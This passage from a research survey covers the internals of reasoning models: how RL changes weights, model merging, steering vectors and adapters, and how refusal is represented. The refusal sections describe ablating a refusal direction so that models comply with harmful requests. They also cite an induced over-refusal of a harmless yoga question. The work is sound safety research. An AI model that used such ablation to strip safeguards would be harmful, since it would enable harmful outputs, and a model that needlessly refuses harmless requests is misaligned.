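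A more specific test looked at individual weights. The researchers rebuilt each matrix from its principal directions alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Rounding complicates this test too, because principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a bigger update before its stored value changes. Comparing the float32 master copies would show whether training actually updates the principal weights less.

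Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing some of the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and training the rest with reinforcement learning for 500 steps. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 56.9% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 58.4% |
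| Random choice | 74% | 56.9% |

The order matches the account's prediction, but the differences are small. Training only the weights that reinforcement learning supposedly avoids still came within about three points of full training. In another test, adapters initialized along the principal directions did no better than ordinary ones and often made training collapse at high learning rates.

The main causal test used Qwen3-4B-Base. Inside an attention head, one matrix (the value matrix) writes a vector and another (the output matrix) reads it. Zhu and colleagues rotated the vector that the value matrix writes and adjusted the output matrix to undo the rotation. If R is the rotation, V the vector and W the output matrix, then

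(V R)(W R)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ Wᵀ = V Wᵀ

because R Rᵀ is the identity matrix. The model computes exactly the same function as before, although the individual weights are different. The researchers rotated layer 25 in this way. In layer 20 they also shuffled the order of the heads, which again leaves the function unchanged. Then they trained the altered model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to the level of chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

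They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model determines where the updates go. The experiment shows that the pattern depends on the starting weights, since the function, and so the task to be learned, stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the role of principal directions. Shuffling the heads moves their weights to new positions, so the overlap by position would fall even if training changed the same weights. The rotation preserves the amounts of stretching but mixes large and small entries, so a pattern that depended only on the size of each weight would also disappear.

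### Merging separately trained models

If each training run changes only a small part of a model, the changes from several runs might be combined without much conflict. The usual method, called model merging, requires no further training. It computes each model's change from the shared starting weights, δ = θ_trained − θ_start, and adds a weighted sum of these changes to the starting weights.

Wu and colleagues merged pairs of public models and found that RL-trained models generally merged badly. Each pair in the table shares a starting model and was merged by taking a plain average of the two sets of weights. The RL-trained pairs are DeepScaleR with RLinf-math (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (7 billion).

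| Pair | Test | Average score of the two models | Score of the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-trained, 7B | GSM8K | 89.1% | 82.4% |
| RL-trained, 7B | MATH | 76.3% | 63.0% |
| Supervised, 7B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Supervised, 7B | MATH | 58.5% | 71.9% |
| RL-trained, 1.5B | GSM8K | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| RL-trained, 1.5B | MATH | 60.2% | 47.3% |
| Supervised, 1.5B | GSM8K | 68.3% | 70.1% |
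| Supervised, 1.5B | MATH | 49.0% | 45.3% |

The merged 7-billion-parameter RL model did worse than the model both had started from, which scored 86.0% and 71.5%, so merging erased the gains and lowered performance further.

Wu and colleagues also found that the updates of two RL-trained models were nearly perpendicular in every layer. This is consistent with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues measured, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. For example, updates of (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) change the same two weights but are perpendicular. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run learns a different fragile "shortcut" and that averaging the models breaks both. But perpendicular updates don't cancel each other, so the angle alone can't explain the damage from averaging.

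Direct conflicts between the weight updates don't explain the drop in performance either. When the researchers merged DeepScaleR with a coding model, the two updates had opposite signs at only 1.9% of the weights, yet the merged model scored 15.2% on a coding test, compared with 36.6% for the coding model alone. Some of the scores also look unreliable. Before merging, the coding model got 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, which is much easier, so the scoring may have missed many correct answers because of their format.

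*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports the opposite result. After merging with one common method, supervised models lost 18% to 36% of their instruction-following performance, while their GRPO-trained counterparts ranged from a 4.6% loss to a slight gain. The pattern held for several base models. Wu and colleagues used checkpoints from unrelated developers and acknowledge having difficulty finding supervised and RL-trained models with the same starting point, so their comparison is less controlled. We can't yet conclude that reinforcement learning makes models easier or harder to merge.

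The size of the updates may also matter. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that the weight changes from supervised training and from RLVR differ in size by a factor of about 30, and that standard methods for merging the two become unreliable.

### From changed weights to circuits

Reinforcement learning changed 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights, or about 94 billion numbers, scattered through nearly every matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues call the changed weights a "subnetwork", but they don't form a small, separate part of the model that does the reasoning. The changes are no more selective in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised blocks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hu and colleagues found that 98% of the matrices in these blocks changed at every one of ten consecutive updates.

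A circuit is defined by what its components compute, so it can include weights that reinforcement learning didn't change. For example, the heads that check answers in the Countdown model read a number from the prompt, and they could rely on pretrained weights to do so. A changed weight may also have no effect on reasoning, and may have changed only because it was small or close to the point where bfloat16 rounds to the next value. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights shows that the model can learn when only the weights in the changed set are updated, but it doesn't identify which of them matter. One way to find out would be to reset groups of them to their original values and measure the drop in accuracy.

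Sparse weight changes are also weak evidence that the reasoning was already present in the base model, because a small change can make a word such as "Wait" more likely and so redirect the rest of the chain of thought. The weight comparisons show that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning while leaving most of the large-scale structure of the pretrained matrices intact. It is therefore reasonable to look for the base model's mechanisms in the trained model, but researchers still have to test each one there.

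## Rebuilding the reasoning gain from small additions to the base model

Instead of comparing two finished models, researchers can start from the base model and add something small until it reasons almost as well as the trained one. They usually measure success as the share of the gap that the addition recovers:

recovery = (accuracy with the addition − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

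If recovery is high and the researchers know what the addition contains, training probably taught the model little else, and the base model could already do the rest. High recovery alone is not enough to show this. Ten million added numbers are a tiny share of a large model but can hold plenty of new knowledge, and an addition that uses the reasoning model as it runs may get abilities from it.

### One vector for each type of reasoning sentence

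In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) call their method constructive model diffing. They hypothesize that a base model can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, such as splitting up a problem or checking a result, and that training mainly teaches it when to use each one. They tested this by building a hybrid of the base and trained models.

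The researchers began by sorting the reasoning model's sentences into types. They averaged the activations over each of about 430,000 reasoning sentences and trained SAEs on the averages. These SAEs had only 5 to 15 features, compared with 65,536 in Galichin and colleagues' SAE, so each feature had to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model then gave the types names such as "Problem Decomposition". When the researchers retrained one SAE with five random seeds, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs.

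Next they trained one steering vector per type in the base model. They ran the base model over text that the reasoning model had written and found the tokens that the base model would not have chosen. The SAE gave each of these tokens a type, and training adjusted that type's vector to make the base model choose the reasoning model's token. A small network learned how strongly to apply the vector. For an activation h and a type c, the steered activation is

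h′ = h + α(h, c) v_c

where v_c is the vector and α is its strength.

For each token of an answer, both models compute their most likely next token from the text so far. If the two tokens match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the SAE selects a type from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model generates the token with that type's vector added.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, and the last column averages recovery over MATH-500, GSM8K and another set of 1,000 competition problems.

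| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Recovery | Tokens steered | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 | 5.9 | 95 |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 | 4.9 | 81 |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 | 5.9 | 62 |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 | 12.2 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 | 12.0 | −2 |
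| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 | 12.5 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18 | 12.9 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 | 23.4 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 | 22.7 | 20 |

For ORZ-32B, the vectors raised the base model's score from 61.1% to 81.8%. The reasoning model scored 95.8%, so the vectors recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the two models, or 60%. Average recovery was about 76% for the four RL-trained models. The paper's abstract gives 11% for the distilled models, but the four in the table average 8.5%. The 11% probably includes QwQ-32B, which brings the average to 10.7%.

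Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas imitation adds new ones. The three models with 32 billion parameters give the fairest comparison because all started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored within 2.5 points of one another on MATH-500. The vectors recovered four times as much of the gain for ORZ-32B as for the other two. QwQ-32B, one of those two, complicates the conclusion because it was also trained with reinforcement learning. Apparently, some imitation beforehand is enough to keep the vectors from recovering most of the gain.

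Low recovery could also mean that the method failed, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 were sorted into one type, "Problem Restatement", so the sorting provided little guidance for the hybrid.

Some of the recovered gain may also come from making the base model write out a solution that a better prompt would have produced. The base models got a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning models were instructed to reason step by step. In the RL-trained pairs, the vectors that the hybrids used most were for calculation, algebra, planning, listing the data and stating the answer. However, the hybrids did sometimes check their work. When asked for the largest possible value of a sum, the ORZ-32B hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried other values until it reached the correct answer, 17.

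### What the reasoning model passes on

The reasoning model still runs alongside the hybrid and decides when and how to steer. Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500 for these models. Applying the vector of a randomly chosen type lowered recovery to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models (−28% and −13%), as did randomising both the vectors and the types (−8% and −1%). Steering at random positions resulted in recovery of −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

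These controls show that the vectors, the types and the positions all matter, but they all keep the reasoning model. A rough count suggests that the steering could carry enough information to produce correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors applied to a few tokens cannot. In a 500-token answer, the ORZ-32B hybrid steers about 60 tokens. Each choice among 15 types carries up to 3.9 bits, so 60 choices carry up to about 230 bits, while specifying a whole number between 0 and 999 takes only ten bits.

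Steering is more likely to leak information from the reasoning model through its timing than through a coded answer. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, and the reasoning model would write 56. The disagreement triggers steering at exactly the token where the base model is about to go wrong, and even a vague push towards "calculation" may be enough to move it to its second choice. Steering at random positions removes this error signal, and recovery collapses, but the claim that training teaches timing predicts the same collapse.

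*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a related algorithm that constrains the updates less. The base model generated the answers, but the experiment used the trained model's token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9%, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8.2% to over 25%, which matches SimpleRL's own accuracy. Conversely, substituting 29 tokens from the base model into SimpleRL's answers lowered accuracy to about 8%. With the DAPO model, changing about 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised the base model's accuracy from 8.2% to over 44%.

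Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids steer only 5% to 12% of tokens, but the reasoning model could still be helping substantially through those tokens. However, it chooses only when to steer and which type of steering to apply, which is much less than supplying the token itself. To settle how much it contributes, one could train a classifier to make both choices from the base model's activations, then run the hybrid without the reasoning model. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a rule that partly removes this dependence by using the base model's uncertainty to select which tokens to replace, although the trained model still supplies the new tokens.

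### Additions trained by reinforcement learning

When the addition itself is trained by reinforcement learning, no second model has to run alongside the base model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, added a vector to the residual stream after each layer, and trained only these vectors with RLVR. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests.

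| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tokens drawn at random by probability | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always the most likely token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector in a single layer (16 in Qwen, 9 in Llama) | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| One vector in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Adding a vector to every layer recovered more than 95% of the gain over the first row. That baseline is easy to improve on, because the untrained Llama model achieves two thirds of that gain just by always choosing its most likely token. Measured against the second row, the vectors recovered 95% of the gain in Qwen and 88% in Llama.

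Each vector is the same at every token of every problem, so it can't contain a rule about when to check or start again. All the timing must come from the frozen model. This strengthens the case that the abilities were already in the base model, but it fits poorly with the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches *when* to use them.

The researchers also trained vectors one layer at a time to see what each does. In Qwen, a vector in the last layer alone closed about half the gap. It mostly raises the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer, as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the prompt of the untrained model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

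The vector in Qwen's second-to-last layer worked through the MLP and directly on the output, leaving the attention patterns almost unchanged. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with line breaks and the marks that open a Python comment. The researchers suggest that this keeps the model from finishing too early. Vectors in earlier layers helped most, but nobody has traced how they work. Their effects change direction as they pass through the network and end up nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained in later layers, so they don't simply reproduce the later vectors' effects.

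The additions can be smaller still. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the two main principal directions of W, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v, which many matrices can share. With 13 such numbers, GRPO raised the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Imitation with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, and imitation has to store them all, whereas a reward marks only what led to success. (The result also shows that reinforcement learning can work along principal directions, which Zhu and colleagues found that it tends to avoid.)

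Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too little to describe a new way of doing mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. But the size of the GSM8K gain, from 76% to 91%, depends on how one measures the starting point, since another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88.2%. The average over six mathematics tests, which is better evidence, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% after full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems.

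### Additions trained by imitation

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that researchers add to a frozen model. The simplest kind changes a weight matrix by a single rank-one term:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

For an input x, the term multiplies b by the number a · x and adds the result to the output. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added such a term to 448 matrices in the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained these terms to imitate 1,000 chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning.

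| Test | Before training | Rank-one adapter | Full training | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Each term produces one number per token, so researchers can read the whole adapter as 448 signals. One is active at the word "Wait". A language model judged that only 22% of the signals had a single clear meaning, compared with 62% of the features in a sparse autoencoder trained on all the signals. The terms in the MLPs mattered most, and without them the model did worse than the original on one of the tests. Steering along single directions was inconclusive. It had a visible effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model tended to write "Wait".

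The adapter's much larger size may explain why this result appears to conflict with that of Venhoff and colleagues, whose vectors recovered only 20% of the gain in a distilled model of the same size. The adapter has close to ten million parameters, so it may well hold new steps as well as a new style. It was also trained to imitate just 1,000 examples, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from 800,000. A gain that fits into a small adapter was not necessarily in the model beforehand.

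Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, aimed for an addition that people can read. They kept the reasoning model's attention heads, put back the base model's MLPs, and trained a sparse network beside each MLP to make up the difference:

reasoning model's MLP(x) ≈ base MLP(x) + W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The added network works like an SAE, but its features describe only what training changed in the MLP, not everything the MLP does. One version was built for the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and another for QwQ-32B, which was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The QwQ version nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy. Combining the base MLPs with the reasoning model's attention, without the added network, produced short answers and little improvement, so the changes in attention alone are not enough. They may still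 be necessary, and the method does not explain them.

A language model classified about 48% of the distilled model's features as general language, 37% as mathematics, science or code, and only 9% as typical of reasoning models. Removing the reasoning features shortened the average answer from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing the general-language features lowered accuracy by 2.7 points but shortened answers only half as much. Much of what distillation changed therefore has little to do with visible reflection.

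Hu and colleagues also traced what led the distilled model to write "Wait" after it had correctly solved an AIME problem. The features that promoted the word drew on the base model's representations and on features that respond to prompt formatting. Neither the proposed answer nor any feature for checking or doubt contributed noticeably. In this case the changes from training seem to produce "Wait" as a reflex, though the base model's MLPs might still do some checking. The result agrees with the earlier finding that a vector from the base model can make a distilled model backtrack. Removing the 2.5% of features involved cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved answer length. Accuracy held on three tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME.

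A token limit may have contributed to the low recovery Venhoff and colleagues found for distilled models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH-500, but their hybrids were limited to 2,048, so a hybrid that adopted the distilled style could reach the limit before finishing its answer. Yet the distilled models themselves scored at least 93% under the same limit, which is hard to reconcile with answers that long.

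### Moving the gain to another model

If the base model supplies most of the ability, an addition trained in one model should also help a closely related model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this with complete sets of vectors. On a scale where a model's own vectors score 1 and no vectors score 0, vectors from the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.55 in its chat version and 0.32 in its mathematics version. Vectors from the Llama base model scored 0.74 in the chat version. Vectors transferred less well from chat models to base models, scoring 0.28 to 0.38, and vectors from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the chat model worse (−0.34). The vectors therefore transfer only partly and are fitted to the model they were trained in.

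Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, moved weights instead of activations. They took two Qwen2.5 models trained on the same data, one with GRPO and one by imitation, and added the difference between their weights to a chat model:

θ_new = θ_chat + (θ_GRPO − θ_imitation)

Adding the vector raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 55.3% to 58.9%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 45.1% to 47.7%. Subtracting it from the smaller model lowered that model's score to 33.4%, which Zbeeb and colleagues take as evidence that the vector contains reasoning ability.

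The subtraction alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a random change of the same size might do similar damage, and they report no such control. Every score comes from a single run. The starting score of 55.3% is also low for a model that scores 76% or 88% in Morris and colleagues' tests, which suggests a problem with the prompt or answer format that many small changes might fix. If the two source models branched from the same starting point, adding the difference also subtracts the effects of imitation training, so some of the gain may not come from reinforcement learning.

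### New abilities or existing ones

Most of these reconstructions support the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. A more direct test gives the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, while its RL-trained version solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 2% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages 99% and the trained model 50%. Training has made the model far more reliable on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

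Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but base models matched or overtook them with many. Qin and colleagues saw a milder reversal in their tiny puzzle solvers that did not backtrack.

Pass@k counts a right answer however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem have a 63% chance of including the right answer. A high score at large k is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks the reasoning.

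The Countdown experiments by Park, Kaur and Arora are the best evidence against the claim that training adds nothing. Reinforcement learning led a model to solve puzzles with expressions that its base model could write but hardly ever used on those puzzles, however many attempts it had.

*Sparse but Critical* helps explain how both sides can be right. At the tokens where the trained and base models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL, so training rarely introduced a new choice. But small changes in the probability of each choice compound over a long solution. If a solution takes 40 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.8, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. Raising the probability to 0.98 lifts the success rate to 45%, even though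 the correct choice was already the base model's most likely one at every step.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. If an ability is anything the base model could write, training can hardly add one, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. If it means solving a problem in a practical number of attempts, reinforcement learning clearly adds abilities. It seems to build them mostly from steps the base model can already take, but the evidence for this comes largely from Qwen models and mathematics, where pretraining may have supplied an unusually large share of those steps.

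## Refusal and other safety behaviour inside reasoning models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could cause harm, and in 2024 refusal looked like one of the simplest behaviours to locate inside a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. They took the difference of means between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, just before the model began its answer. With that direction ablated, the models refused harmful requests far less often and kept their other abilities almost intact. With the direction added, they refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. (A later section covers chat-model families in which refusal directions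 fail.)

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found more than one refusal direction. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models, including some unrelated to safety, such as declining a question that is too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Ablation was more selective, since removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the categories unrelated to safety.

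Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared knowledge refusals ("I don't know") with safety refusals ("I shouldn't") on 213 sets of matched prompts, again in chat models. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and specifies the grounds in later layers. Refusal therefore resembles backtracking, which researchers could also control along two quite different directions.

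### Where in the reasoning the decision falls

A chat model has to refuse or comply in the first few words of its response, whereas a reasoning model's choice can be determined while it processes the request, at any point in its chain of thought, or at the transition from the chain to the answer.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the refusal decision in four open models. Three of them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, are distilled models with no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training of their own. The fourth is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment.

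The researchers collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five public test sets. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers to each chain, up to 25 answers in all. A judge model that saw only the prompt and the answer gave each answer a compliance score:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal term is either 0 or 1, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1, so an outright refusal scores 0 and a detailed harmful answer scores close to 1. The judge was a copy of gpt-oss-20b, one of the models under study, but its scores on a sample of 200 answers were similar to GPT-4o-mini's.

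They then compared two standard deviations for each prompt, one over all its answers and one over the answers from a single chain. Suppose a prompt has two chains with five answers each, and every answer from the first chain scores 0 while every answer from the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all ten answers but 0 within each chain, so the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model writes. If both chains led to the same mix of refusals and harmful answers, the two figures would be about equal.

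For this comparison the researchers added 500 borderline prompts, because gpt-oss-20b refused most of the original ones.

| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation with the prompt fixed | With the prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

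The averages for the distilled models are weaker evidence than they look, because a standard deviation computed from five answers tends to be too low. If a model complied 10% of the time whatever chain it wrote, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.17 over five. Individual prompts are stronger evidence. For one of them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five chains, and the researchers sampled ten answers from each. Every answer from three of the chains scored 0 and every answer from the other two scored 1, which would almost never happen by chance. The drop for gpt-oss-20b, from 0.045 to 0.003, is also far too large to be explained by small samples, and shows that the model's decision is nearly certain once its chain is fixed.

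Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted the resampling method of *Thought Anchors* to find the point of decision within a chain. For each of two models, they picked 32 prompts on which the chain clearly determined the outcome, cut each chain off at successively later points, and let the model finish ten times from each point. The variation among the completions collapsed early in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after the first sentence, but shrank gradually over the whole chain in gpt-oss-20b.

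They then gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B only the opening sentence from one of its own chains of thought and let it continue 15 times. For one request about a crime, two openings that restated the request in nearly the same words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The distilled model seems to do little real deliberation after such a sentence, however long it keeps writing.

The same openings had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Of the 28 openings for which the paper prints results, across six prompts, 23 scored on the same side of 0.5 in both models. The other five had middling scores in the Llama model and higher ones in the Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the link between openings and outcomes from R1. That is plausible, but they did not test the openings on R1 or on a model distilled from a different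 teacher, and some openings may steer any model toward refusal or compliance.

The decision is more gradual in gpt-oss-20b, but reinforcement learning may not be the reason. This model is the only one of the four with documented safety training, and reasoning about written safety rules could by itself spread the decision over many sentences. It is also larger and had different pretraining. The prompts differed too, since each model wavered on different ones, and the printed examples for gpt-oss-20b are mostly milder.

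*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) provides some further evidence on timing, using probes applied throughout the reasoning of seven models. The probes' predictions of harmful answers stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while their predictions on mathematics were still improving at 4,000. However, the mathematics chains vary sixfold in length, so a fixed number of tokens covers very different shares of them.

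### Refusal directions in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions for the four models by taking the difference in mean activations between cases the model consistently refused and cases where it consistently complied. They computed one direction from the tokens just before the chain of thought and another from the chain itself. The two were not very similar in any of the models, so more than one direction probably contributes to refusal.

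On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, ablating the chain version raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average compliance score to 0.89, while ablating the prompt version raised it only to 0.29. This suggests that the refusal signal in this model forms mostly during the reasoning, which is consistent with the importance of the opening sentence. In the other three models, ablating either version had about the same effect.

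The researchers conclude that ablating a single direction works less reliably than in chat models, since the average score on 24 prompts reached only 0.5 to 0.6 in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. But they compare this with an earlier study that used different prompts and a different score, and the 24 prompts were probably among the hardest, because every model refused them. Ablation made refusals rare in all four models on the full set of 487 held-out prompts, so a single direction still accounts for much of refusal in reasoning models.

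There is better evidence that the direction isn't cleanly separate from other abilities. After ablation, scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found minimal damage in chat models. With the prompt version removed, 40% of gpt-oss-20b's chains never ended. Refusal may share machinery with reasoning in general, but small disturbances can also add up over the thousands of tokens in a long chain. Ablating a random direction would show how much of the damage comes from this accumulation.

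### A refusal signal that falls away at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict from the last token whether a model would refuse, then applied it to every token of the chain of thought. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the chain and dropped sharply at the final few tokens, which form the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. They called this drop the refusal cliff and examined it most closely in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

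Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in the models they call Qwen3-Thinking and Phi. They class both as RL-trained, although only some Qwen3 models had reinforcement learning. As with gpt-oss-20b, the reason may be better safety training rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The closing marker is the same in every chain, so any information that distinguishes a harmful case at that point must come from earlier text through attention. The researchers fed each attention head's output separately into the probe and found a few heads that pushed strongly against refusal. In the two distilled models, switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful answers from between 19% and 38% to below 10%. The researchers also ran safety training on only the 700 examples with the largest drops, which reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 6%. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced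 them to between 1% and 2.5%.

The cliff appears to put the decision to refuse or comply at the end of the reasoning, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence often settled it in one of the same models. The probe's training data may explain the conflict. Every refusal in the data was a response to a harmful request, and every other example came from ordinary chat, so the probe could have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than refusal. The high plateau would then mean that the model recognises the harm, and the drop would mean that it has moved on to writing an answer, perhaps long after the outcome was settled. This can't be the whole explanation, because cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, which suggests that the later reasoning leads the model to comply on at least some prompts.

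### Recognising harm without refusing

Several chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two positions in the prompts of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction and end the prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

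Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that saying "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by producing words typical of refusal.

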